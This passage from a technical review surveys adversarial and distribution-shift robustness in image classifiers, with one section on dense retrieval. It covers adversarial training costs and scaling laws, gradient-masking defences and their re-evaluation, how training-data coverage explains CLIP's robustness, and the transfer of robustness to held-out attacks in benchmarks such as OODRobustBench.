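These theorems cover two-layer networks and data in nearly perpendicular clusters, which are very different from deep networks and photographs. Vardi and colleagues also had to assume that the training set was smaller than the number of dimensions, or at least that few examples were exactly at the margin. But in their experiments, the predicted change still flipped almost every label when the training set was much larger than that.

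The theory shows that ordinary training can miss a robust network, but results in the same literature also show that adversarial training isn't always needed to find one. Li and colleagues proved that ordinary training reaches the best possible order of robustness if the labels name the individual clusters instead of just the two classes. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) shows that, in a setting like that of Frei and colleagues, replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version of it produces a robust network.

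### Size with and without adversarial training

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested whether size alone makes a network more robust. Kurakin and colleagues took Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and multiplied the number of filters in each layer by a factor between 0.5 and 2. At each width they trained one network normally and another adversarially. The training attack took a single gradient step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. Wider networks were more accurate on clean photographs, so Kurakin and colleagues measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy.

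Without adversarial training, this ratio peaked at an intermediate width. With adversarial training, it rose consistently with width and came close to 1 against one-step attacks at double width.

Training on a one-step attack made a network more robust to that attack, but training on random noise did not. When the attack changed pixels by up to 8/255, a normally trained network scored 37.9%. Training on the attack raised this to 76.2%, while training on random changes of up to 16/255 lowered it to about 35%.

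Adding two blocks of layers raised accuracy under a one-step attack from 27.2% to 30.0% in the normally trained network and from 74.5% to 75.6% in the adversarially trained one, so extra depth didn't produce the same contrast as extra width. The adversarially trained network had little room to improve, since its clean accuracy was only 77.6%.

The training also gave almost no protection against stronger attacks. Under an attack that took many small steps towards the least likely class, still within 8/255, the adversarially trained network scored 3.0% and the normal one 1.8%. Under another iterative attack, the adversarially trained network scored 23.5%, slightly below the normal network's 26.4%. The ratio tended to rise with width under iterative attacks, with some exceptions, but never came near 1. The experiment is good evidence that size helps after adversarial training, but mostly against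 the weak kind of attack used in training.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks, but they saw no benefit and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. A year later, Mądry and colleagues trained successfully on iterative attacks on CIFAR-10, and RobustBench lists their network's accuracy under attack as 44.04%.

A similar contrast appears in text search. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, studied models that turn queries and documents into vectors and rank documents by how well their vectors match the query's. Their English models had between 0.5 and 82 million parameters. On search tasks from unfamiliar fields, the loss fell smoothly with size, following

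$$L(P)=\left(\frac{M}{P}\right)^{\mu}+\delta$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $\delta$ is a floor that no model size gets below, and $M$ and $\mu$ are fitted constants.

Liu and colleagues then attacked the rankings by replacing important words in low-ranked documents with synonyms, which moved those documents up. For models with standard training, the loss under attack fluctuated too much for the formula to fit. After adversarial training, the formula fitted well, with an $R^2$ of 0.908 for model size and 0.995 for the amount of training data. The fitted $\mu$ for model size was 1.14, so doubling the parameters would cut the loss above the floor by about 55%.

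This evidence supports the view less than it first appears to, because models without adversarial training also tended to improve with scale, though erratically. Adversarial training made models more robust at every size and made the gains from scale predictable. Liu and colleagues suggest that it had these effects because the models had been trained on similar attacked documents, so the gains may not be as predictable for a new kind of attack.

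### What adversarial training costs

With the usual ten-step attack, each step of adversarial training costs about nine times as much as a step of ordinary training, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Extra compute also buys little. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted the best accuracy under attack, in percent, to the training compute $C$:

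$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86\;C^{\,0.01}$$

With this exponent, ten times as much compute raises an accuracy of 60% to about 61.4%, while carbon emissions rise about ninefold. The fit is loose ($R^2$ of 0.76), and networks trained with synthetic pictures gained more from extra compute than those trained without them. Debenedetti and colleagues also rebuilt an earlier training recipe with a published score of 63.58% but got 59.92%, despite checking their code and settings carefully.

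Bartoldson and colleagues got further by choosing the size of the network and of the dataset more carefully. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted the loss as

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are. The fit implied that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. With the same compute, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% accuracy under attack, compared with 70.69% for the record holder, which had 267 million parameters. A larger run then set a new record of 73.71%.

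That run is still the top entry on RobustBench, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top entry scores 42.66% under attack and 75.22% on clean images. These are low scores for tiny images and an attack limit of 8/255.

More scale is unlikely to close the gap. In Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off at about 90%, even with perfect synthetic data. They estimate that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their record run, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips.

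Part of the remaining error comes from the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that the record network got wrong. Assuming that people would get all the others right, they estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%. They classed 727 pictures as invalid because the attack had left no clear object or had made the picture look like a different class. Without those pictures, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49%. The human estimate is rough, since it rests on three team members and on attacks aimed at the network rather than at people, but it suggests that 100% is the wrong target for this test.

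### Robustness from architecture alone

If the right architecture were enough, an engineer could avoid most of this training. RobustBench doesn't allow a fair comparison of vision transformers with convolutional networks, because that would require training both on the same data against the same attack. The best transformer on its CIFAR-10 list, an XCiT-L12, scores 57.58% under attack, about 16 points below the best convolutional network. But a small convolutional network trained on 100 million synthetic images scores 58.50%, so much of the difference could come from the training data. The effect of training is easier to see because many entries share an architecture. Those that use WideResNet-28-10 score anywhere from 0.0% to 67.73%.

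Several architecture changes on the list were less robust than they first appeared. A WideResNet with an added block based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% once the attacker also tried pictures made to fool the network it was built from. The score of another defence, which lets only the strongest units in each layer fire, fell from 18.50% to 7.40% under a stronger attack. Training that aims at robustness but doesn't include attacks can also fail. ClusTR, which trains the network to group pictures into clusters, scores 0.00%.

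The best-known recent attempt is *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), which feeds a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet several copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. It also attaches classifiers to the network's intermediate layers. An attack that makes the final layer label a dog as a car often leaves the intermediate layers' label as "dog", so combining the layers should make the network harder to fool. The combining method, CrossMax, rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then uses the median or $k$-th highest score for each class instead of the average.

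Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that a network without adversarial training reached about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result would have been higher than that of every adversarially trained network at the time. Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could recognize, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat", as attacks on robust networks often do.

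Most of this robustness turned out to be gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer points towards nearby adversarial examples, although they still exist. The pixel-rounding defence mentioned earlier is a simple example. A masked network resists attacks that follow its gradient but does badly against attacks that find adversarial examples in other ways.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the network from the published code and attacked it on 100 test images. The table gives its accuracy in percent as they improved the attack step by step.

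| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Plain gradient attack, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| + made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| + gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| + more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average, attacking that copy, and then showing the resulting pictures to the original network. These pictures worked better than ones made by attacking the original directly, so CrossMax was mainly hiding the gradient rather than making the network robust. The random noise and shifts also hid the gradient. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around a picture and found a spiky surface that became much smoother when they fixed the random draws. An attacker can get a similar smoothing effect by averaging the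 gradient over many draws.

To check whether the original evaluation could have found the problem, they also retrained the network's last layer so that every input had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on the modified network. The attack found the example only 60% of the time, so its failures against the real defence were weak evidence of robustness. The recognizable changes were also weak evidence, since the network kept them even as its accuracy under attack fell to between 11% and 14%.

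Fort found a bug in the first version of the attack used in the re-evaluation, which allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The figures in the table come from the corrected attack and apply only to networks without adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also reported 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100 for networks with some adversarial training, but they had not released those models, so Zhang and colleagues could not attack them.

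## The view that coverage of the training data explains both

Adversarial training and web-scale data both expose a model to unusual images during training. On the coverage view, this exposure fully explains the resulting robustness. CLIP recognizes drawings because the web is full of them, and a network copes with noise because an engineer added speckle noise to its training images. If this view is right, removing the relevant examples from a broad dataset should destroy incidental robustness, and robustness training should help only with disturbances that resemble the ones used in training.

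### Narrowing down the source of CLIP's robustness

CLIP differed from earlier ImageNet classifiers in several ways, so its high effective robustness had several possible causes. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the captions that describe the classes at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards the model for matching each image to its own caption rather than to others.

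They ruled out the number of images as an explanation without running a new experiment, relying on the subset experiments by Taori and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues. Those experiments used far fewer images than CLIP's 400 million, so the conclusion requires a large extrapolation.

To isolate the effect of training on captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, which already had class labels. They trained one network to match the photographs to this text and another, with the same image architecture, to predict the labels. On most natural shifts, the two networks had roughly the same relationship between standard and shifted accuracy, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained network with CLIP's text encoder, which had learned from all 400 million captions,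 raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

They also tried the reverse, keeping a dataset that makes CLIP robust (15 million captioned Flickr pictures) and removing nearly all the language. They trained a network with SimCLR on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same pictures with full captions. The two had similar effective robustness.

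They tried over a hundred combinations of wording for the test-time captions, some with random words around the class name. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses has the same effect. As for the loss, models trained on ImageNet with other contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness.

That leaves the kind of images. Fang and colleagues describe CLIP's training data as more diverse but did not identify which property of the data matters. *Interpreting CLIP* mentions a related result by Shi and colleagues (2023), who measured ordinary accuracy on Flickr pictures as well as on ImageNet. By that standard, no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others. So some of CLIP's apparent advantage may come from measuring ordinary accuracy only on ImageNet.

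### Removing near matches to the test images

Web data might simply contain near copies of the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. They measured how close a test image $t$ is to a training set $\mathcal{D}$ as

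$$s(t,\mathcal{D})=\max_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\ \cos\bigl(g(t),\,g(x)\bigr)$$

where $g$ is a separate CLIP model that turns an image into a vector, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. CLIP correctly labelled 35% of test sketches whose closest match scored about 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a match close to 1. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had a near duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

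Sketches with close matches might also be easier for other reasons, so the team changed the training data. They started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION images and added ImageNet. For each test sketch, they deleted every LAION image that was closer to it than the closest ImageNet image was. This removed 8.3 million images and left a training set that was, by this measure, no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

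A CLIP model trained from scratch on the remaining images scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. But a model trained on ImageNet with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. The equivalent deletion for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's performance and attributed the rest to the scale and diversity of the data.

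This counts against the simplest version of the coverage view, in which a model needs a near copy of the test image. But the deletion rule is based only on the single closest match. After the deletions, about 8.9 million LAION images were still nearly as close to a test sketch as the rule allowed, compared with about 131,000 ImageNet images. Sketches of other objects also remained, and the team left open whether CLIP could combine sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognize sketches of dogs.

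Another of their results fits the coverage view better. CLIP averaged 50.7% on six ImageNet test sets when trained on all 200 million images, and had the same average when trained on only the 100 million most similar to those test sets, so the less similar half did not raise the average.

### Removing a whole visual style

The 2023 team had considered deleting every sketch from the training data, but could not decide whether the category included things like tattoos or small drawings on mugs. A year later, an overlapping team, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), sorted 19,000 LAION images by hand into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases, mostly by whether fine texture was preserved. As described in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, they trained classifiers on these labels, applied them to the whole collection and kept only the images that were classified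 with the most confidence. This left 57 million natural images, mostly photographs, and 16 million renditions. Using the same classifiers, they found that at least 6.4% of the images in the 2023 dataset were still renditions after deletions for all six test sets, compared with 7.9% before.

They then trained CLIP models on equally large datasets with and without renditions. They tested the models on five sets of natural images and seven sets of renditions, after removing misplaced pictures from each set. The table gives the average accuracy for each type of image, in percent.

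| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 57 million random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. Adding more natural images didn't close the gap with a model trained on random LAION images. At every dataset size from 4 to 57 million images, the model trained without renditions was only about 0.4 times as accurate on most of the rendition tests. Its effective robustness on renditions was much closer to that of networks trained on ImageNet.

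Mayilvahanan and colleagues present this as a direct challenge to the 2023 conclusion. But the two experiments are compatible if CLIP needs examples of a style but not close matches to particular test pictures. Deleting near matches would then have little effect on performance as long as millions of other renditions remain.

On other shifts (ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A), the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as CLIP models trained on ordinary LAION data. This may be because web photographs include odd angles and cluttered rooms that ImageNet lacks, but the team did not test this by removing such photographs. Natural images also helped somewhat with renditions, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

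### The same pattern in robustness training

The 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues are the clearest evidence that trained robustness depends on coverage. Their networks failed on a kind of noise left out of training. Lack of capacity was not the cause, since one ResNet-50 could reach high accuracy on all eight distortions it was trained on. Adding uniform noise to the training of other networks seemed to help with a few unfamiliar distortions, but those networks had also trained for twice as long, which may account for most of the improvement.

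Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how similar a training augmentation is to a test corruption. They used

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[h(t(x))-h(x)\bigr],\qquad d=\min_{a\in A}\ \bigl\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\bigr\rVert$$

Here $h(x)$ is the last hidden layer of a network trained without the augmentations under study, and $f(t)$ is the average shift in that layer when an alteration $t$ is applied to images. $d$ is the distance from the average corruption $c$ to the nearest of many alterations $A$ sampled from the training scheme. Using the nearest one makes sense because a few similar training examples can be enough for robustness. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, error on impulse noise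 stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

In one study, researchers trained a CIFAR-10 network on each of the 512 combinations of nine simple image alterations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between error and the distance from the altered training images to the corrupted images was above 0.6. Some alterations help against corruptions whose names suggest no connection. For example, shifting a picture sideways helps against motion blur because the training scheme sometimes overlays several shifted copies, which looks like blur.

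If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. The team built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten furthest from ImageNet-C, keeping the average difficulty for a standard network about the same as on ImageNet-C. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation performed. The table gives plain error rates in percent for ResNet-50. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, AugMix blends several simple alterations, and DeepAugment distorts a network's internal representation of the image.

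| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian's advantage over standard training fell from 8.8 points to 1.1. The broader methods' gains also shrank, but by less than half, perhaps because a broad mixture is more likely to contain something close to a new corruption. Five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop. For example, the error of a network pretrained on Instagram pictures rose only from 38.1% to 39.2%.

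### What counts as similar

The coverage view can be made to fit any result by stretching the meaning of "similar". A model's success on a new input can always be attributed to similar training data, and its failure to a lack of it. Salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise look much alike to a person, but a network trained on one failed on the other. An adversarial example is even harder to explain, because it is almost identical to an ordinary picture both to the eye and in its pixel values. A defender could answer that the two pictures are far apart in the network's own features. But a network can't give them different labels unless their final features differ, so that answer would fit every adversarial example.

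*LAION-C* introduces six distortions meant to be absent from web data, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures. One of its arguments that they are novel is that models find them harder than the distortions in ImageNet-C. This is circular if novelty is also supposed to explain why they are hard. The paper also gives a more independent measure, a statistical distance between sets of image features. By that measure, its pictures are about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

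Even so, a large model pretrained on LAION images scored 88.2% on pictures with a checkerboard of altered brightness and 24.6% on pictures covered in stickers. Fine-tuning on the distortions raised these scores to 97.8% and 67.4%. Coverage explains the improvement but not the high checkerboard score before fine-tuning. On both distortions, the best models did much better than the best of 19 human observers.

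A measure of similarity can also predict less well when the setting changes. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, fine-tuned CLIP on some kinds of picture and tested it on others. Similarity to the closest pretraining image, which had predicted zero-shot accuracy well, was now only a weak predictor. How closely CLIP had matched each test picture to its correct label before fine-tuning was a much better one. Accuracy was almost zero for the worst-matched pictures and nearly perfect for the best-matched ones. But this score measures what the model had learned rather than what its data contained, so it can't show that coverage was the cause.

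The more convincing experiments define similarity before training or testing the models. Both Mayilvahanan studies did so, although the 2024 team wrote its labelling rules after examining the test sets, so the boundary between styles was designed to suit those sets. The 2023 study also used one CLIP model to measure similarity when explaining the success of another. A larger CLIP model gave similar rankings, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.93, but it could share the same errors.

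Mintun and colleagues come closest to a fair test, but their measure still fails in some cases. It predicted error poorly for changes in brightness. It also placed one of the new corruptions, a type of blue noise, far from ImageNet-C, yet every augmentation they tried helped against it. The best one cut the error from 68.6% to 34.9%. Training on photographs repainted in other artistic styles reduced error on ImageNet-C from 58.1% to 52.4%, although these pictures look nothing like the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that repainting mainly helps with fine-grained disturbances, which is plausible, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

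Coverage also does little to explain the effect of architecture. ResNeSt, a redesigned ResNet, had an error of 44.4% on ImageNet-C and 41.6% on the new corruptions, at least 13 points below the standard ResNet-50 on both. Differences in training may account for some of that lead, but the lead was no smaller on the less familiar corruptions.

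## Does trained robustness in image models reach new attacks and new data?

An adversarially trained classifier may face ordinary test pictures altered by an attack that training didn't include, or the familiar attack on pictures from a new source. On the coverage view, robustness should fall in both cases, and fall more the further the new input is from the training examples. The view that robustness must be trained for depends on at least some of it carrying over, because defenders rarely know in advance which attack they will face.

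Many attacks differ only in how they measure the size of a change. If $\delta$ lists the changes to all the numbers in a picture, the three usual measures are

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_1=\textstyle\sum_i|\delta_i|$$

The limit of 8/255 per pixel in earlier sections is an $L_\infty$ limit. Researchers also often use an $L_2$ limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The $L_2$ limit rules out changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255, because that change has an $L_2$ size of 1.74, but it allows changing a single number by 0.5, about 16 times the $L_\infty$ limit. Each limit therefore allows some changes that the other rules out, so a network that withstands every change within one limit may still fail on changes that only the other allows.

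### Transfer between types of attack

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes against five types of attack. Three types limited the $L_\infty$, $L_2$ or $L_1$ size of the change to the picture. The fourth limited the change in the representation that JPEG compression uses, and the fifth, called elastic, warped the picture. Each type had six or seven strengths, each double the one before, making 32 attacks in total. The team tested every trained network against every attack.

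Attack types are hard to compare fairly because an elastic distortion and a pixel change have no common unit. Robustness can seem to transfer badly just because the tester paired a mild version of the training attack with a severe version of another. Kang and colleagues therefore relied on patterns that held however the attacks' strengths were scaled. Training against strong elastic distortions generally raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against all the other attack types. Changing the units can't turn that drop into a gain, so robustness training can make a network weaker against attacks it wasn't trained on.

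Training against $L_2$ attacks transferred better than training against $L_\infty$ attacks. It gave slightly lower accuracy against $L_\infty$ attacks and higher accuracy against every other type.

Robustness to an attack at one strength may not carry over to other strengths of the same attack. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that networks trained against weak attacks failed against strong ones, and that training against strong attacks reduced accuracy on clean images and under weak attacks.

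### 706 models on new data and under new attacks

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 models on both new attacks and new data. Of these, 396 were trained against $L_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, 239 against $L_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10, and 56 against $L_\infty$ attacks on ImageNet. The remaining 15 were trained against other attacks or against corruptions.

The 23 data shifts are the 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C and four natural shifts for each of the two datasets. For ImageNet, the natural shifts are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Taori and colleagues had mostly measured accuracy on unattacked shifted photographs. Li and colleagues attacked the shifted pictures too, using the attack from each model's training. Their summary score gives natural shifts and corruptions equal weight.

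The tests of new attacks used the ordinary test pictures and six held-out attacks. One attack allows larger changes than in training, using the same measure of size, and another uses a different measure. ReColor changes colours, and StAdv moves pixels slightly. PPGD and LPA allow any change that keeps the picture similar to the original, as judged by a neural network. No test combined a new attack with new data.

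The table gives accuracy in percent for five CIFAR-10 models trained against $L_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255. Adaptive smoothing mixes the outputs of a robust network and an accurate one. HAT reduces the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training. Hypersphere embedding makes the network classify by the angles between feature vectors.

| Model | No attack | Training attack | Training attack, new data | Held-out attacks |
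|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 with synthetic pictures | 93.2 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 35.8 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.2 | 69.5 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| HAT | 88.1 | 60.9 | 35.1 | 30.2 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 85.1 | 53.8 | 32.4 | 46.2 |
| Fast adversarial training | 83.3 | 43.3 | 25.3 | 24.8 |

The first model held the record until Bartoldson and colleagues beat it. Under the attack used in its training, it got 70.7% of ordinary pictures right but only 44.4% of shifted ones. Part of this drop occurred because the model was less accurate on shifted pictures even without an attack, at 76.0% compared with 93.2% on ordinary ones. The attack also succeeded more often on shifted pictures, changing about 42% of the model's correct answers, compared with about 24% on ordinary pictures.

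On average, the $L_\infty$ models for CIFAR-10 lost 18 points both on new data and under held-out attacks. The $L_2$ models lost 20 points on new data and 42 under held-out attacks, and the ImageNet models lost 27 and 22. Li and colleagues point out that the most robust models lose the most points. Averaged over both kinds of test, the first model in the table lost about 30 points and the last about 18. But both lost a little over 40% of their starting scores, so the first model's extra robustness carried over in proportion.

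Some losses were much larger than average. CIFAR-10 models lost 30 points in fog, 32 under changed contrast and 38 on renditions. HAT lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, where the average loss was 9. Li and colleagues don't explain why HAT lost so much more.

### The trend line and its ceiling

For most data shifts, a linear fit predicts robustness on shifted images from robustness on ordinary ones, with an $R^2$ above 0.9. Miller and colleagues found a similar trend for accuracy, but OODRobustBench argues that this did not guarantee one for robustness, because accuracy and robustness often trade off against each other. The fit is weaker for noise, fog, contrast, ImageNet-A and renditions of the CIFAR-10 classes.

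Robustness to the training attack predicts robustness to some new attacks much better than others. For attacks that use other sizes or other $L_p$ measures (the family that includes $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$), the $R^2$ is above 0.7. Among the $L_\infty$ models for CIFAR-10, however, it barely predicts robustness to StAdv or LPA. A high RobustBench ranking is therefore fairly good evidence that a model will resist attacks with a different pixel limit, but almost no evidence that it will resist small spatial distortions.

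Li and colleagues also extended each line to a hypothetical model that is perfectly robust to its training attack on ordinary pictures:

$$\text{ceiling} = 100\times\text{slope}+\text{intercept}$$

| Training | Ceiling on new data | Ceiling under held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ | 43% | 52% |

The slope for fog on ImageNet is about 0.1, so a model with ten more points of robustness on ordinary photographs has only about one more point on foggy ones.

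The 43% ceiling is a long extrapolation that assumes future models will follow the same linear trend as current ones. The best ImageNet model in the benchmark scored 59.8% under attack on ordinary photographs and 23.6% on shifted ones. The ceiling also depends partly on accuracy without an attack, which accuracy under attack can't exceed. This model classified only 45.8% of the shifted photographs correctly without an attack. Broader training data might raise that figure, as it did for CLIP, and the ceiling would then rise too.

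### Corruptions and attacks need different training

Training against corruptions gave almost no protection from attacks. CARD-Deck, then first in RobustBench's corruption ranking, scored 96.5% on ordinary pictures and 83.5% on shifted ones without an attack. Under the standard $L_\infty$ attack, it scored 1.0% on ordinary pictures and 0.5% on shifted ones, and under the held-out attacks it scored 0.0%. PLAT, another leading method for corruptions, scored 0.1% or less in all three attack tests.

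Adversarial training can also make a network less accurate under everyday effects. In one case it lowered accuracy in fog from 85.7% to 55.3%, and it also lowered accuracy under changes of contrast and smoothly varying noise. These effects alter large areas of a picture gradually, whereas adversarial training mainly teaches a network to withstand changes in finer detail. Ordinary networks rely heavily on such detail. One network reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only detail so fine that the pictures looked plain grey to people. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail has to rely more on the coarse patterns that fog disturbs.

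Critics argued in 2019 that adversarial training replaces one set of superficial cues with another, and that researchers should stop concentrating on small pixel changes. The researchers they were criticizing accepted the practical objection, agreeing that models need to withstand a much broader set of changes, but defended their theory of why adversarial examples exist. They replied that they had aimed to show that networks use patterns people can't see, and that finding more such patterns would support their case.

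The large losses under fog and contrast changes on OODRobustBench fit the objection. But the objection doesn't apply to every corruption, and Li and colleagues credit adversarial training with making accuracy on many corrupted images higher and more predictable. *Generalist++* (2025) reports an adversarial training method that does consistently better on corruptions than other such methods, but this doesn't settle the objection, which is about how adversarial training compares with ordinary training.

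### Training against a wider set of changes

If a model is robust only to attacks close to the one it was trained on, one remedy is to train against a broader attack. In perceptual adversarial training, the attack can make any change that keeps the picture within a set LPIPS distance of the original. LPIPS compares two pictures using a neural network's internal features, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. Small changes to pixels, colours and positions can all fall within the limit.

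In Li and colleagues' tests, a perceptually trained ResNet-50 averaged 48.4% accuracy on the four held-out attacks that aren't $L_p$ attacks, compared with 19.1% for a ResNet-18 with standard $L_\infty$ training. The ResNet-50 was less accurate without an attack (71.6% against 83.4%) and under the standard $L_\infty$ attack (28.6% against 49.4%). Its advantage on the four held-out attacks is partly an artefact, because two of them use LPIPS, which its training also used.

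Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, tried to widen protection without choosing a broader attack. They split a network into a feature extractor $h$ and a final classifier. Let $S$ be the threat model used in training and $T$ a larger one that contains it, and let $N(x)$ be the set of pictures that an attacker limited by threat model $N$ can make from $x$. They define the variation of the features as

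$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_x\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2$$

and prove that

$$R_T-R_S\le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

Here $R_S$ and $R_T$ are the average worst-case losses under the two threat models, $\sigma$ limits how fast the classifier's output changes with the features, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss changes with the output. The bound holds because the original picture and its attacked version both belong to $T(x)$, so their features differ by at most the maximum in the definition. Their losses therefore differ by at most $\rho\sigma$ times that maximum, and the loss on the original is at most the worst-case loss under $S$.

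A defender who doesn't know $T$ can't compute $V(h,T)$, so variation regularization reduces $V(h,S)$ instead. The penalty it adds to the usual adversarial loss is proportional to the largest feature difference that the training attack can produce. This helps if low variation under $S$ implies low variation under $T$. Dai and colleagues proved this implication for $L_p$ attacks when the features are a well-behaved linear function of the picture, but not for deep networks. The method can extend trained robustness, but it can't produce robustness if $S$ contains only the unaltered picture, because $V(h,S)$ is then zero for every network.

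The table shows the effect on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 against $L_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255. In the StAdv column, the attacker may use either StAdv or the training attack. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands every attack that Dai and colleagues tried, including ReColor.

| Training | No attack | Training attack | $L_\infty$, 12/255 | StAdv | All attacks |
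|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 82.8 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| With variation regularization | 72.9 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

The last score is five times as high, but the network still fails on seven images out of eight, and its clean accuracy fell by ten points. Adding the penalty to perceptual training worked better, raising accuracy against LPA from 9.8% to 30.8% without reducing clean accuracy.

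None of these methods improved robustness much on new data. Li and colleagues tested networks with the standard $L_\infty$ attack on images from a shifted distribution. Accuracy under attack was 30.2% with standard adversarial training, 31.4% with variation regularization, 16.8% with perceptual training and 22.4% with training on four attacks at once.

Adaptive smoothing and hypersphere embedding did far better against held-out attacks than the trend predicted. The large gain from adaptive smoothing is surprising because the method mixes in a network chosen for its accuracy. Li and colleagues used standard versions of the held-out attacks, so gradient masking could account for part of the improvement, and the results need checking with adaptive attacks.

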